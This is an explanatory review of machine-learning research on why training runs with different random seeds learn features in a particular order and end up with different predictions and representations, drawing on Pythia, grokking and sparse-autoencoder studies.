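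This would fit Trott's previous-token heads, which form at a consistent point in training but in different places. However, the simplified transformer has only one layer, so it can't explain why the heads' layer varies between runs.

### Modular addition as a tie

Networks that learn modular addition settle on different frequencies in different runs, which seems to contradict a fixed order. Kunin and colleagues attribute this to how the numbers are encoded. They trained a network with 18 neurons on addition modulo 20, and represented each number by a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies from strongest to weakest. The maximum utility rises with the cube of the strength, so each wave had eight times the maximum utility of the next. Since κ = 3 here, a weaker wave would have needed to start about eight times larger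 to overtake the next stronger one.

Most studies of modular addition instead give each number its own input unit. This "one-hot" input contains every frequency at the same strength, so which one the network learns first depends on the initial weights, not the data. That fits the proof by He and colleagues that each frequency is equally likely to dominate a given neuron. The theory therefore predicts that the order of learning will differ between seeds on this task, because of a symmetry that ordinary text doesn't have.

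The rows in Baherwani and colleagues' bit-string task are tied in the same way. Exact ties must be rare in text, but near ties could be common among the many skills that are only occasionally useful.

The prediction is less clear for the permutation networks of Chughtai and colleagues. These networks consistently learned the sign representation first, so the candidates were not all tied, but Kunin and colleagues have not yet extended their analysis to such groups.

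### Simple statistics before complex ones

The second explanation concerns the kind of information a network uses. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained the same network, from the same initial weights, on three imitations of this dataset. The simplest reproduced only each pixel's average value and the correlations between pairs of pixels within each class. The other two came from image generators and also captured more complex patterns.

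They tested all four networks on real photographs. For about the first 50 steps, the network trained on the crudest imitation was as accurate as the one trained on real photographs. The networks trained on the two better imitations matched that network's accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. So during the first 50 steps, the network trained on real photographs learned nothing useful from them beyond averages and pairwise correlations.

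A single neuron trained to separate two classes illustrates why the order of learning might be the same in every run. While its weights are small, the neuron responds almost linearly to its inputs, and its first updates depend only on the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. As the weights grow, terms that multiply several inputs together start to affect the updates, which then also depend on more complex statistics of the inputs.

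In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real data, then tested them on images of one class edited so that their averages and pairwise correlations matched those of another. At around step 1,000, one type of network assigned over 40% of these images to the other class, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Later in training, networks did this much less often. Because the edits changed the networks' answers, this is strong evidence that the networks relied on these statistics early in training.

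"Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity" tests language models on two kinds of artificial text generated from the statistics of Pythia's training data. In one, each token appears with its usual frequency, whatever comes before it. In the other, each token depends only on the one before it. A model that knows only token frequencies should predict the first kind well, while a model that expects real sentences should do worse.

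In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss on text based on single tokens and on text based on pairs of tokens fell to a low point between about steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for the single-token text. The later improvement seems to come from a different skill, because by then the larger models can work out the statistics of an unusual text while reading it.

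Belrose and colleagues checked ten seeds at three of the smaller sizes and five seeds at 410 million parameters, and found that the seed had very little effect on these curves. They also retrained two small models with a warm-up of 14,300 steps, ten times the usual length, which did not consistently change the shape of the curves. Pythia's shared warm-up is therefore unlikely to produce the order in which models learn these statistics. The result is weaker evidence about timing, because a curve can keep its shape and still shift by some number of steps.

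### Strength or simplicity

The two explanations usually make the same prediction, because simple statistics tend to be strong. Word frequencies, for example, are simple and help with every prediction a language model makes.

An experiment with handwritten digits partly separates them. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, added one bright pixel to each image, whose position depended on the digit, so the network could identify the digit from either its shape or the pixel. The pixel is arguably the simpler clue, but a network trained with ordinary gradient descent on small batches relied almost entirely on the shape for much of training. The network relied more on the pixel when it was brighter.

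This suggests that strength, rather than simplicity, determines the order of learning. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two, though, because digits also differ in their average pixel values, which makes some of the information about shape simple too.

### Features that build on other features

Networks may learn some features in a fixed order because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a theory of this for networks with many layers. In its simplified version of training, each layer selects the combinations of its inputs that have the strongest simple correlations with the correct answer. The next layer then selects from combinations of those features.

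A pattern that is too complex to find in the raw input can become a simple combination of features from an earlier layer. A network might not be able to detect corners, for example, until it has learned to detect edges. Such a dependency would fix the order even for features of equal strength. Induction heads may be a real example, since they need a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

To a first approximation, the data determine which directions a layer amplifies, and the seed, which sets the random initial weights, affects only how the layer's neurons mix those directions. A feature has to stand out from the noise in a finite dataset, so the number of examples affects which features the network can learn.

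Dandi and colleagues tested their procedure by using it to distinguish animals from vehicles in photographs. With little data and little training time, it did better than networks trained one layer at a time by gradient descent. This shows that the procedure finds useful features, and in other experiments these features resembled the ones gradient descent finds early on. But the derivation assumes that the layers start with extremely small weights and learn one after another, which is not how most networks train.

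### Noise, depth and larger initial weights

Most of these results describe gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps and no randomness from batches. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) added the noise that comes from training on random batches. In saddle-to-saddle learning, a network moves from one near-standstill, or saddle point, to the next. In experiments with a six-layer linear network, the network still learned the components in order of strength, but took longer to learn each one. The noise affecting a component also peaked before the network had fully learned that component. Batch noise alone therefore doesn't seem to change the order, at least in linear networks.

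Depth may be a bigger problem because, according to the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for deeper networks, adding layers makes it easier for a weak component to be learned before a strong one. With six layers of weights, a component half as strong would be learned first if it started about 1.2 times larger in every layer. In the six-layer experiment, the components were still learned in order of strength, but there were only five.

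The theory also requires small initial weights. With κ = 2 and utilities of 1.0 and 0.5, raising the initial size from 0.001 to 0.1 reduces the required head start from 32 times to about 3 times. With very large initial weights, no neuron is dormant and the features hardly change during training.

Even in the idealized sequence, a network can drop something it has already learned. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved exactly which jumps occur, and when, in a network that multiplies each input by two weights and adds up the results. In one of their examples, the correct values for two inputs are −0.2 and 2. The network first learns +0.2 for the first input, then drops that input and learns 1.6 for the second, and reaches the correct pair in the last jump. A skill that disappears partway through training may therefore be a normal stage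 of learning. Diagonal networks are also the only case in which Kunin and colleagues proved that their procedure matches gradient flow.

### Optimizers that change the order

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, a recent optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, adjusts each update to have the same size in every direction it covers. Dragutinović and colleagues analyzed a simplified version of Muon in a two-layer linear network. In this setting, a and b grow at the same constant rate for every component, so u grows as t² and reaches s at a time proportional to √s. All the components grow together, and the weakest finish first. In the example of the animals and plants above, the component common to all four would finish last.

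Unlike exponential growth, growth at a constant rate also doesn't amplify small initial differences, so in this simplified setting the seed should have even less influence on the order of learning.

Another optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization, is designed to find solutions whose loss barely rises when the weights change slightly. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) tested it on a small diagonal network with six features, numbered from weakest to strongest. With one seed, the features grew in sequence from the third to the sixth. With another seed, the features still grew one after another, but the details of the order differed.

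Even if every seed learns in the same order, that order may hold only for one optimizer. Most of the theory covers plain gradient descent, while Adam has long been the default for training deep networks.

### What researchers have tested in transformers

The evidence from transformers is strongest for simple statistics. Refinetti and colleagues found the same progression in vision transformers. The Pythia results cover ordinary language models and many seeds, but they concern only the statistics of sequences of up to four tokens, and the models learn most of these statistics early in training.

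For strength, theory and experiment match most closely in attention without softmax. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that gradient descent learns the heads of such a model one at a time, while simplified Muon learns them all together. They also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax, which generalized to new but related data when trained with ordinary gradient descent but not with Muon. This result is consistent with a difference in how the heads develop, but it doesn't test predicted jump times.

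Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that real loss curves often have no visible steps, so their theory may apply only in some conditions. One could test it in a language model by estimating the utilities of different attention patterns early in a run and predicting from them which skills the model will learn next. If the theory is right, skills whose utilities are far apart should be learned in the same order across seeds, and the order should vary mainly among skills whose utilities are close. Copying a string of numbers would be a good first skill to test, because the Pythia seeds learned it at such different times.

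## Whether runs with equal loss have learned the same thing

Two training runs can learn skills in the same order, finish with the same loss and still make different predictions. Loss is an average over many tokens, so one run can do better than the other on some tokens and worse on others, and the two averages can still be equal. Runs can also differ internally in ways that hardly show until someone trains them on a new task.

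### Measuring the gap between two seeds

To measure the gap in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two runs that predict p and q in a context x, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)],

where the sum covers every token y in the vocabulary. They averaged this over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on.

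Suppose a language has only ten words, and runs A and B each predict the next word in two contexts. Each run divides the probability it doesn't give to the right word equally among the other nine.

| Stage | A's probability for the right word | B's probability for the right word | Loss of each run | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither run uses context | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
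| Each has learned one context | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.76 |
| Each has learned both | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 |

From the first row to the second, both runs improve by the same amount but become much less alike. If both had learned the first context instead, their divergence would be zero but their loss would still be 1.20, so you can't tell the two cases apart by loss alone.

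Correlation can also misrepresent how close two models' predictions are, as Fehlauer and colleagues point out. Two untrained models give nearly the same probability to every token, but their small random deviations are unrelated, so the correlation is close to zero. Two models that have learned only word frequencies can have a correlation near 1 even if one is much more confident than the other. The high correlations that Michaelov and colleagues found from step 80 onwards therefore don't prove that the models' probabilities were close.

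### Four phases

Fehlauer and colleagues applied the measure to five PolyPythias seeds at each of the five model sizes. They found four phases:

| Steps | Divergence between seeds | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Predictions stay close to uniform, and the learning rate is very low |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Predictions come to match overall word frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Models begin to use context |
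| 2,000 to the end | Falls slowly, mainly in larger models | Models start to benefit from long contexts, a sign of induction heads |

The step numbers are approximate because each checkpoint they used comes at about twice the step of the one before.

Runs that rely on word frequencies make the same predictions, but context can improve predictions in many ways, and two runs may learn different ones first, as in the second row of the ten-word example. This explains how the seeds can diverge while every run's loss keeps falling.

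Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilize training, because runs with different seeds start to become more alike at about the time these heads form. The only evidence for this is the timing, and several other things happen between steps 1,000 and 2,000, including the end of the learning-rate warm-up.

The warm-up could also affect the phases themselves. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that some of what they saw may be an artefact, because the fastest changes happen while the learning rate is still rising. But they also point out that the three smallest models have the same learning rates and still differ in how alike their seeds become, which suggests that the warm-up doesn't explain all the differences between sizes. The rising rate alone is unlikely to explain the reversal at step 256, because the rate rises both before and after that step.

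The phases were broadly the same when the models had to choose the grammatical sentence in a pair. The MultiBERTs also diverged and then slowly became more alike, though they have no checkpoints early enough to show the first two phases. Agreement between the Pythia seeds on benchmark questions, measured by Cohen's kappa, also peaked early and fell, but it didn't recover, so runs can apparently move closer in their probabilities without agreeing on more answers.

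### Small models and rare words

In the last phase of training, same-size runs with different seeds became more alike faster in larger models. Runs of the smallest models hardly became more alike at all, and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. One of the five seeds is seed 3, whose 410-million-parameter run failed, so the other runs of that size are probably closer to each other than the average over all five.

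The average divergence also hides large differences between words. Runs with different seeds end up close on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differ more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they end further apart than they started. The divergence was 0.06 at one position where the next token was "'t", as in "don't", and 2.87 at another where it was "LEY", a fragment of a word in capitals.

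Runs with different seeds also agree closely on tokens that the finished model predicts very easily. Among harder tokens, agreement depends little on how hard the token is. These results fit the idea that runs agree where the training data largely determine the prediction. The seed matters more for words that appear only a few times in the training data.

### Similar outputs from different representations

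Even a small divergence between outputs doesn't show that two networks represent their inputs in similar ways. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved this for a class of models that includes standard language models. These models turn an input x into a vector f(x), assign a vector g(y) to each possible output y, and calculate

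p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, their vectors must match after a linear transformation such as a rotation or stretch, provided the vectors span the whole space. But they need not match if the probabilities are merely close. The proof uses two models that arrange the same clusters of inputs in different orders. Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers, so their outputs become nearly identical while the clusters stay where they are. In one simulation, the divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but their representations remained almost entirely unrelated.

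This proves that such pairs exist but doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues did find a milder case in image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. Two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other between cars and horses. The two runs' outputs still differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1.

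### 278 runs and a new task

Differences in representation matter in practice if they affect what a model can learn next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 small transformers that differed only in their seed. Yang and Park first trained, or pretrained, the models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. The statements identified cities only by number, so a model had to infer each city's location from its relations to the others.

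Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model, training it further to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups and accepted answers within 10°. To do well, a model needs to place the two groups on a common map.

The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. The correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.41, so loss accounted for only 17% of the variance in accuracy. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, two scored at least 30%, about as many as expected from 27 random runs.

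The remaining differences in loss don't explain the result. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same loss, and accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem either, since the median run scored 89% on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning.

Most of the runs varied less than the range suggests. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored no more than 20.5%, about the highest score among models without a common map, and only three scored 40% or more. In most pairs of runs, both would therefore have failed in much the same way. The seed matters here because success was rare and loss could not predict which runs would succeed.

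Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen runs ten times each and found that the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy, more than the random choices made during fine-tuning. Success seemed to depend on the combination of initial weights and data order.

### Copying a representation and copying outputs

To find out whether the representation caused these differences, Yang and Park transferred it from a strong run, the teacher, to a weak one:

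1. They continued the weak run's pretraining on ordinary statements, with a penalty equal to the squared distance between its layer 5 activations and the teacher's.
2. They fine-tuned it on the angle task and kept the penalty in place.
3. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with a penalty on the divergence between the two models' output probabilities instead.

They also tried this on a model whose pretraining had never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

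| Model receiving the copy | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher's outputs copied | Teacher's representation copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weak run | 9.6% | 7.3% | 28.0% |
| Second weak run | 7.5% | 7.3% | 27.1% |
| Model with two separate groups | 8.0% | 7.8% | 32.0% |

Training the two weak runs to copy the teacher's outputs reduced their divergence from the teacher from 0.060 to 0.026 and from 0.095 to 0.021, but did not improve their accuracy. A penalty five times as strong raised accuracy only to 11% and 10%. Pulling a weak run towards its own earlier representation didn't help either, so the benefit came from the teacher's representation and not from the penalty itself.

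This is much stronger evidence of causation than a correlation across seeds, but the transfer was only partial. The teacher came from the group that scored at least 40%, and Yang and Park don't know which property of the teacher's representation mattered.

It is also unclear how well a run's ordinary fine-tuning score measures the quality of its representation. Yang and Park copied 274 teachers into the same weak run. The resulting accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's own accuracy when fine-tuned with a penalty on changing its representation. In a smaller comparison of 29 teachers, the gains from copying didn't increase with the teacher's ordinary fine-tuning score (correlation −0.21). Copying seems to transfer a representation that already supports the task without much change. Ordinary fine-tuning can spoil such a representation, so a run can have a good one and still score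 badly.

In a separate experiment, the researchers gave the network a correct map by feeding it each city's true coordinates throughout training. Accuracy rose from 17% to 90%, but it stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates between cities.

### The same test on Pythia

Because the main experiment used tiny models and an artificial language of city numbers, Yang and Park repeated part of it on the ten Pythia seeds at 160 million and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people, such as which city each person lives in and which country the city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the training data also included questions about which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on this question for the other 160 people, so the models had to combine two facts.

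After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. Each seed had a single fine-tuning run, so some of this spread may come from fine-tuning. The larger models also include the two PolyPythias outliers, which may widen their range.

Copying a strong seed's representation helped here too. Copying layer 10 of 12 raised the accuracy of the weakest 160-million-parameter seed from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% for a control that pulled the seed towards its own original representation. At 410 million parameters, copying one of the last layers raised two weak seeds from 28% and 37% to between 47% and 56%. Copying early layers helped no more than the control. Copying outputs again left accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though the models came to choose the same next token as the teacher 92% to 96% of the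 time.

One of the two teachers at 410 million parameters had scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, about the same as the weakest seed. Yang and Park chose it because it did well with the penalty on changing its representation. Copying a weak seed's representation in the same way would show whether the teacher's quality matters in Pythia, or whether any other seed's representation would help.

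### Variation in the measuring tool

Interpretability researchers often compare networks by the features they contain, but the tool that finds the features has a random seed of its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here h is the original list of activations, z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets most features to zero. Each column of W₂ is a feature's direction in activation space. A typical feature might respond to percent signs or to words like "often".

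Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only their initial weights differed. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize total cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

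The language model never changed in these comparisons, so all the variation came from the autoencoders. Two autoencoders trained on a single network might share only 42% of their features, so a 35% overlap between autoencoders trained on two different Pythia seeds would not mean that the networks differ in 65% of their features. Researchers need to train several autoencoders on each network and check whether those from different networks overlap less than those from the same network.

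Much of the difference between autoencoders seems to lie in how they divide up the same information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features' individual directions differed between autoencoders, but together they lay in a similar region of activation space.

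After training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable. But when Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 model with random weights, the large group of stable features disappeared. The stable features therefore seem to reflect something the language model learned, and they are a better basis for comparing networks.

Sparse autoencoders can also perform similarly while learning different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens could preserve a model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million. In one setting, only 2% of its features closely matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder, compared with 29% after training on 50 million tokens.

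Some measurements avoid this difficulty because they don't need a second trained network. The copying experiments, for example, used raw activations. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how models distribute attention over the tokens of a document. Agreement averaged 0.82 between Pythia models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.97 between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The seed comparisons used longer documents, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the networks themselves clearly differ.

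### Whether the differences shrink with scale

Fehlauer and colleagues provide some evidence that larger models trained from different seeds become more alike late in training, so the differences may not matter in frontier models. However, the largest model in the study has only 410 million parameters.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures how fast the differences shrink in several model families. It combines the predictions of separately trained models by averaging their log probabilities, and measures disagreement as the resulting drop in loss, which is zero if the models agree completely. In the second row of the ten-word example, each run has a loss of 1.20 and the combination has a loss of 0.69, so the disagreement is 0.51.

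Disagreement fell in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger would have between 17% and 37% less disagreement. Even at the fastest of these rates, halving the disagreement would require a model 32 times larger.

As models got larger, the errors they shared fell faster than their disagreement. For example, among DataDecide models trained on web text with different seeds, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by 31% and shared error by 42%. Differences between runs therefore make up a growing share of the remaining error, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the lowest possible loss. Disagreement fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict, and it was higher on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

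These results concern outputs, and there is much less evidence about representations. Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, but only in toy classifiers with layers of 16 to 256 neurons. In the Pythia fine-tuning test, the gap between the best and worst seeds was 11 percentage points at 160 million parameters and 24 at 410 million. The outliers may explain some of that increase, but there is no sign in this test that the pretraining seed matters less in larger models. Repeating the test on bigger models with several seeds, such as the DataDecide family, would show whether larger models also differ less in what they can learn next, as they do in their predictions.

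## Whether initial weights, data order or hardware cause the differences

Two runs of the same recipe can begin to differ because they start from different initial weights, process the text in a different order, or run on hardware that rounds their calculations differently. Most studies of seeds change the initial weights and the data order together, so their results don't show which one matters.

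### What a seed controls

Researchers can isolate one source of the differences by varying it and holding the others fixed, for example by training ten models from different initial weights on identical batches. This works only if they know what their seed controls, which differs between codebases even though papers would describe all the results as variation "across seeds". In GPT-NeoX, the software behind Pythia, a new seed changes the initial weights, the order of the documents and how they are packed into sequences. In some other pipelines, the seed isn't passed to the code that shuffles the data, so every run processes the same text in the same order. In Ootani's grokking experiments, the seed determines the training examples and their order, but the initial weights are the same in every run.

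Holding the other sources fixed has a second drawback, which is that the answer may depend on the values at which they are fixed. A grid avoids this by training every set of initial weights on every data order. The score of each run is then

score = mean + effect of weights + effect of order + interaction + noise.

The interaction is the part that depends on the particular pairing. The table shows two invented cases, with accuracy in percent.

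| | No interaction: order 1 | No interaction: order 2 | Interaction: order 1 | Interaction: order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Weights B | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

In the first case, weights A beat weights B by 20 points with either order. In the second, A beats B by 30 points with order 1 and loses by 30 with order 2. Both sets of weights then average 25%, as do both orders, so neither source has an effect of its own, and the differences come entirely from how weights and orders are paired. Someone who trained only with order 1 would wrongly conclude that A is a better starting point.

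### The Pythia runs meant to separate weights from order

The PolyPythias suite includes six extra runs at 160 million parameters to separate the effects of data order and initial weights. Van der Wal and colleagues describe them on the download page as three "data-seed" runs that differ from the original only in data order, and three "weight-seed" runs that differ only in initial weights.

In August 2026, Nishida and colleagues used these runs to see what affects their measure of data influence, which scores a text by how far it moves the weights towards their final values. The kinds of text with the most influence changed over training in nearly the same way in all the weight-seed runs. The data-seed runs varied somewhat more, so the researchers suggested that data order may matter slightly more than initial weights.

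That comparison now looks unreliable. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the released weight-seed models did not use different seeds for their initial weights. If so, Nishida and colleagues compared a change of data order with almost no change. The weight-seed runs would almost certainly have agreed, and their agreement would not be evidence about the effect of initial weights.

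The problem doesn't affect the main PolyPythias runs, in which both the initial weights and the data order vary. If the mislabelled runs share both, any differences between them show how much hardware or some other uncontrolled factor can change a full run of 300 billion tokens.

Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with new initial weights and the original data order. They also retrained the original Pythia model on the same system, so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of different hardware or software for effects of the new weights.

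### A hundred pairings

In November 2026, Yang and Park chose ten of their 278 small transformers, ranging from the worst to the best at the angle task after fine-tuning. They paired each model's initial weights with each model's data order, which meant pretraining 90 new models from start to finish.

Three of the ten original pairings scored between 30% and 41%, and four scored between 6% and 13%. Only two of the 90 new pairings reached 30%. The weights from the best original run averaged 15% with the other nine data orders, and its data order averaged 18% with the other nine sets of weights. Across the ten seeds, a run's original score correlated at −0.12 with how well its weights did in the new pairings and at 0.02 with how well its data order did.

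The new pairings behaved much like fresh random runs. In the full set of 278 runs, 5.4% scored at least 30% and 22% scored above 20.5%, a level that models without a common map of the cities don't exceed. At those rates, about five of 90 new runs would score at least 30% and about 20 would score above 20.5%. The grid of new pairings had two and 14, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance.

These results suggest that reusing a good run's initial weights or data order alone isn't enough to reproduce its advantage. However, a correlation of −0.12 from ten points has a 95% interval from about −0.70 to 0.55, so the weights could still have a moderate effect on their own. Each pairing of weights and data order also had only one run, so an interaction between them can't be distinguished from noise, including noise from fine-tuning.

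Yang and Park also point to their best new pairing of initial weights and data order, which scored 36% although the two runs it came from had scored 30% and 25%. They argue that neither component alone can explain this. Separate effects of the weights and the order could explain it without an interaction, if one run had good weights and a mediocre order and the other had the reverse. If the two effects add up, the opposite pairing should score 30 + 25 − 36 = 19%. Repeating a few pairings several times would be a better test, because it would show how much a score varies when both the weights and the order stay the same.

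### Rounding errors that decide an outcome

Even then, two runs may not match, because computers keep only a limited number of digits. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Training consists largely of long sums. A processor divides each sum among several threads, then combines their partial sums. Changing the number of threads can regroup the sum and alter the last digits. Moving from a CPU to a GPU has the same effect on a larger scale, because the GPU uses different code for each operation.

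Ootani measured how this affects grokking by training each seed twice with the same data split, batches and initial weights. The last column of the table gives the number of changed outcomes to expect if the two runs of a seed were independent, given the overall success rates.

| Change | Seeds | Grokked before | Grokked after | Outcome changed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thread to 4 threads | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 | 115 |
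| CPU to GPU | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 | 25 |

With four threads instead of one, 28 seeds that had failed to grok did so, and 21 that had grokked no longer did. One seed's best accuracy on unseen sums rose from 25% to 100%, and another's fell from 80% to zero. But the overall success rate barely changed. The 95% interval for the change runs from a drop of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 6.9 with four threads, and from a drop of 9.8 to a rise of 7.8 with a GPU.

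The two experiments look quite different when their changes in outcome are compared with the number expected from unrelated runs (last column). Changing the number of threads caused fewer than half that number, while moving to a GPU caused about three quarters of it. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement, was 0.57 in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. Of the 14 seeds that failed on the CPU, nine grokked on the GPU. Ootani treats the experiments as similar because about a sixth to a fifth of seeds changed their outcome in each.

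The second figure is uncertain because the number of changed outcomes ranged from 8 to 23 as Ootani varied the accuracy required for success between 60% and 80%. The experiments also used different amounts of weight decay, so the device may not have caused the contrast.

Runs with 4 and 16 threads gave identical results for every seed, and the final weights were identical to the last bit in the one pair Ootani compared. Sixteen threads evidently grouped the sums the same way as four. A run is therefore repeatable, at least on a CPU, if its software and hardware are fixed, but the researcher's choice of settings can determine whether it succeeds.

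Ootani reports that Summers and Dinneen had already found in 2021 that changing the seed, the GPU library's choice of routines or the order of summation produced statistically indistinguishable amounts of variation. This seems odd, because changing the order of summation alters only rounding errors, while changing the seed gives the network entirely new initial weights.

### What a single changed weight can do

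The explanation may be that training amplifies small differences until their original size no longer matters. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested this on image classifiers by removing every other source of variation:

1. Train a network up to some step t.
2. Copy it, and add a small change to the weights of the copy.
3. Train both networks to the end on identical batches, with all other randomness fixed as well.
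4. Compare the two final networks.

For the comparison, they blended the two sets of final weights, θ and θ′, as Li and Shen did with Pythia models, and calculated the loss barrier, where α is the first network's share of the blend:

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)].

If both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. A barrier near zero suggests that both runs ended in the same low-loss region, so the change in step 2 made little lasting difference. A high barrier means that the straight path between the two networks passes through networks with much higher loss.

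Altering a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same changes caused much lower barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, still produced a barrier.

Two networks can have a high barrier between them just because their neurons are in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues also tried aligning the neurons, but this did not lower the barriers. A better alignment might exist, but pairs with higher barriers also had internal representations that differed more, so the runs had probably learned different functions.

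Larger batches, a longer warm-up and a wider, shallower network made training less sensitive, while the Adam optimizer and weight decay made it more sensitive. Even combining the longer warm-up with the wider network did not remove the effect at the start of training.

Kwok and colleagues ran their main experiments on small networks and a dataset of small photographs. They studied language models only in fine-tuning, which starts from weights that are already far from random. If the 0.5% figure applied to Pythia, the most sensitive period would last about 700 steps, but the figure for a language model could be very different.

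If training does amplify tiny early differences in this way, there is no good way to divide the variation among its sources. Suppose that runs with different initial weights, data orders and rounding have a standard deviation of 5 points, and that fixing the weights and the order still leaves 4.9. Fixing those two sources would remove only 4% of the variance, even though any one of the three can start the divergence on its own. This fits the result from 2021, and it would also explain why the pairings in Yang and Park's grid look like fresh draws.

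### How much of the initial weights survives

Some features of the initial weights have predictable effects. In networks trained on modular addition, Ding and colleagues found that frequencies that started strong usually survived, even when the data and the network's other initial weights changed. This leaves open how long such effects last in other networks.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with initial weights at 25 overall scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, using ten seeds at each. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128, accuracy on the training images was at least 99.5% at every scale. But average accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

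Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam or Muon shrank the gap from about 26 points to about 4. Well-tuned gradient descent, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the training images, removed the gap and reached 94.2%.

The two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues analyzed shows how such a memory can persist. There, a component's strength in the output is u = ab, and gradient descent with very small steps increases a² and b² at the same rate. The difference a² − b² therefore stays at its initial value forever, even after the error has reached zero. Weight decay λ makes it shrink:

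a² − b² ∝ e^(−2λt),

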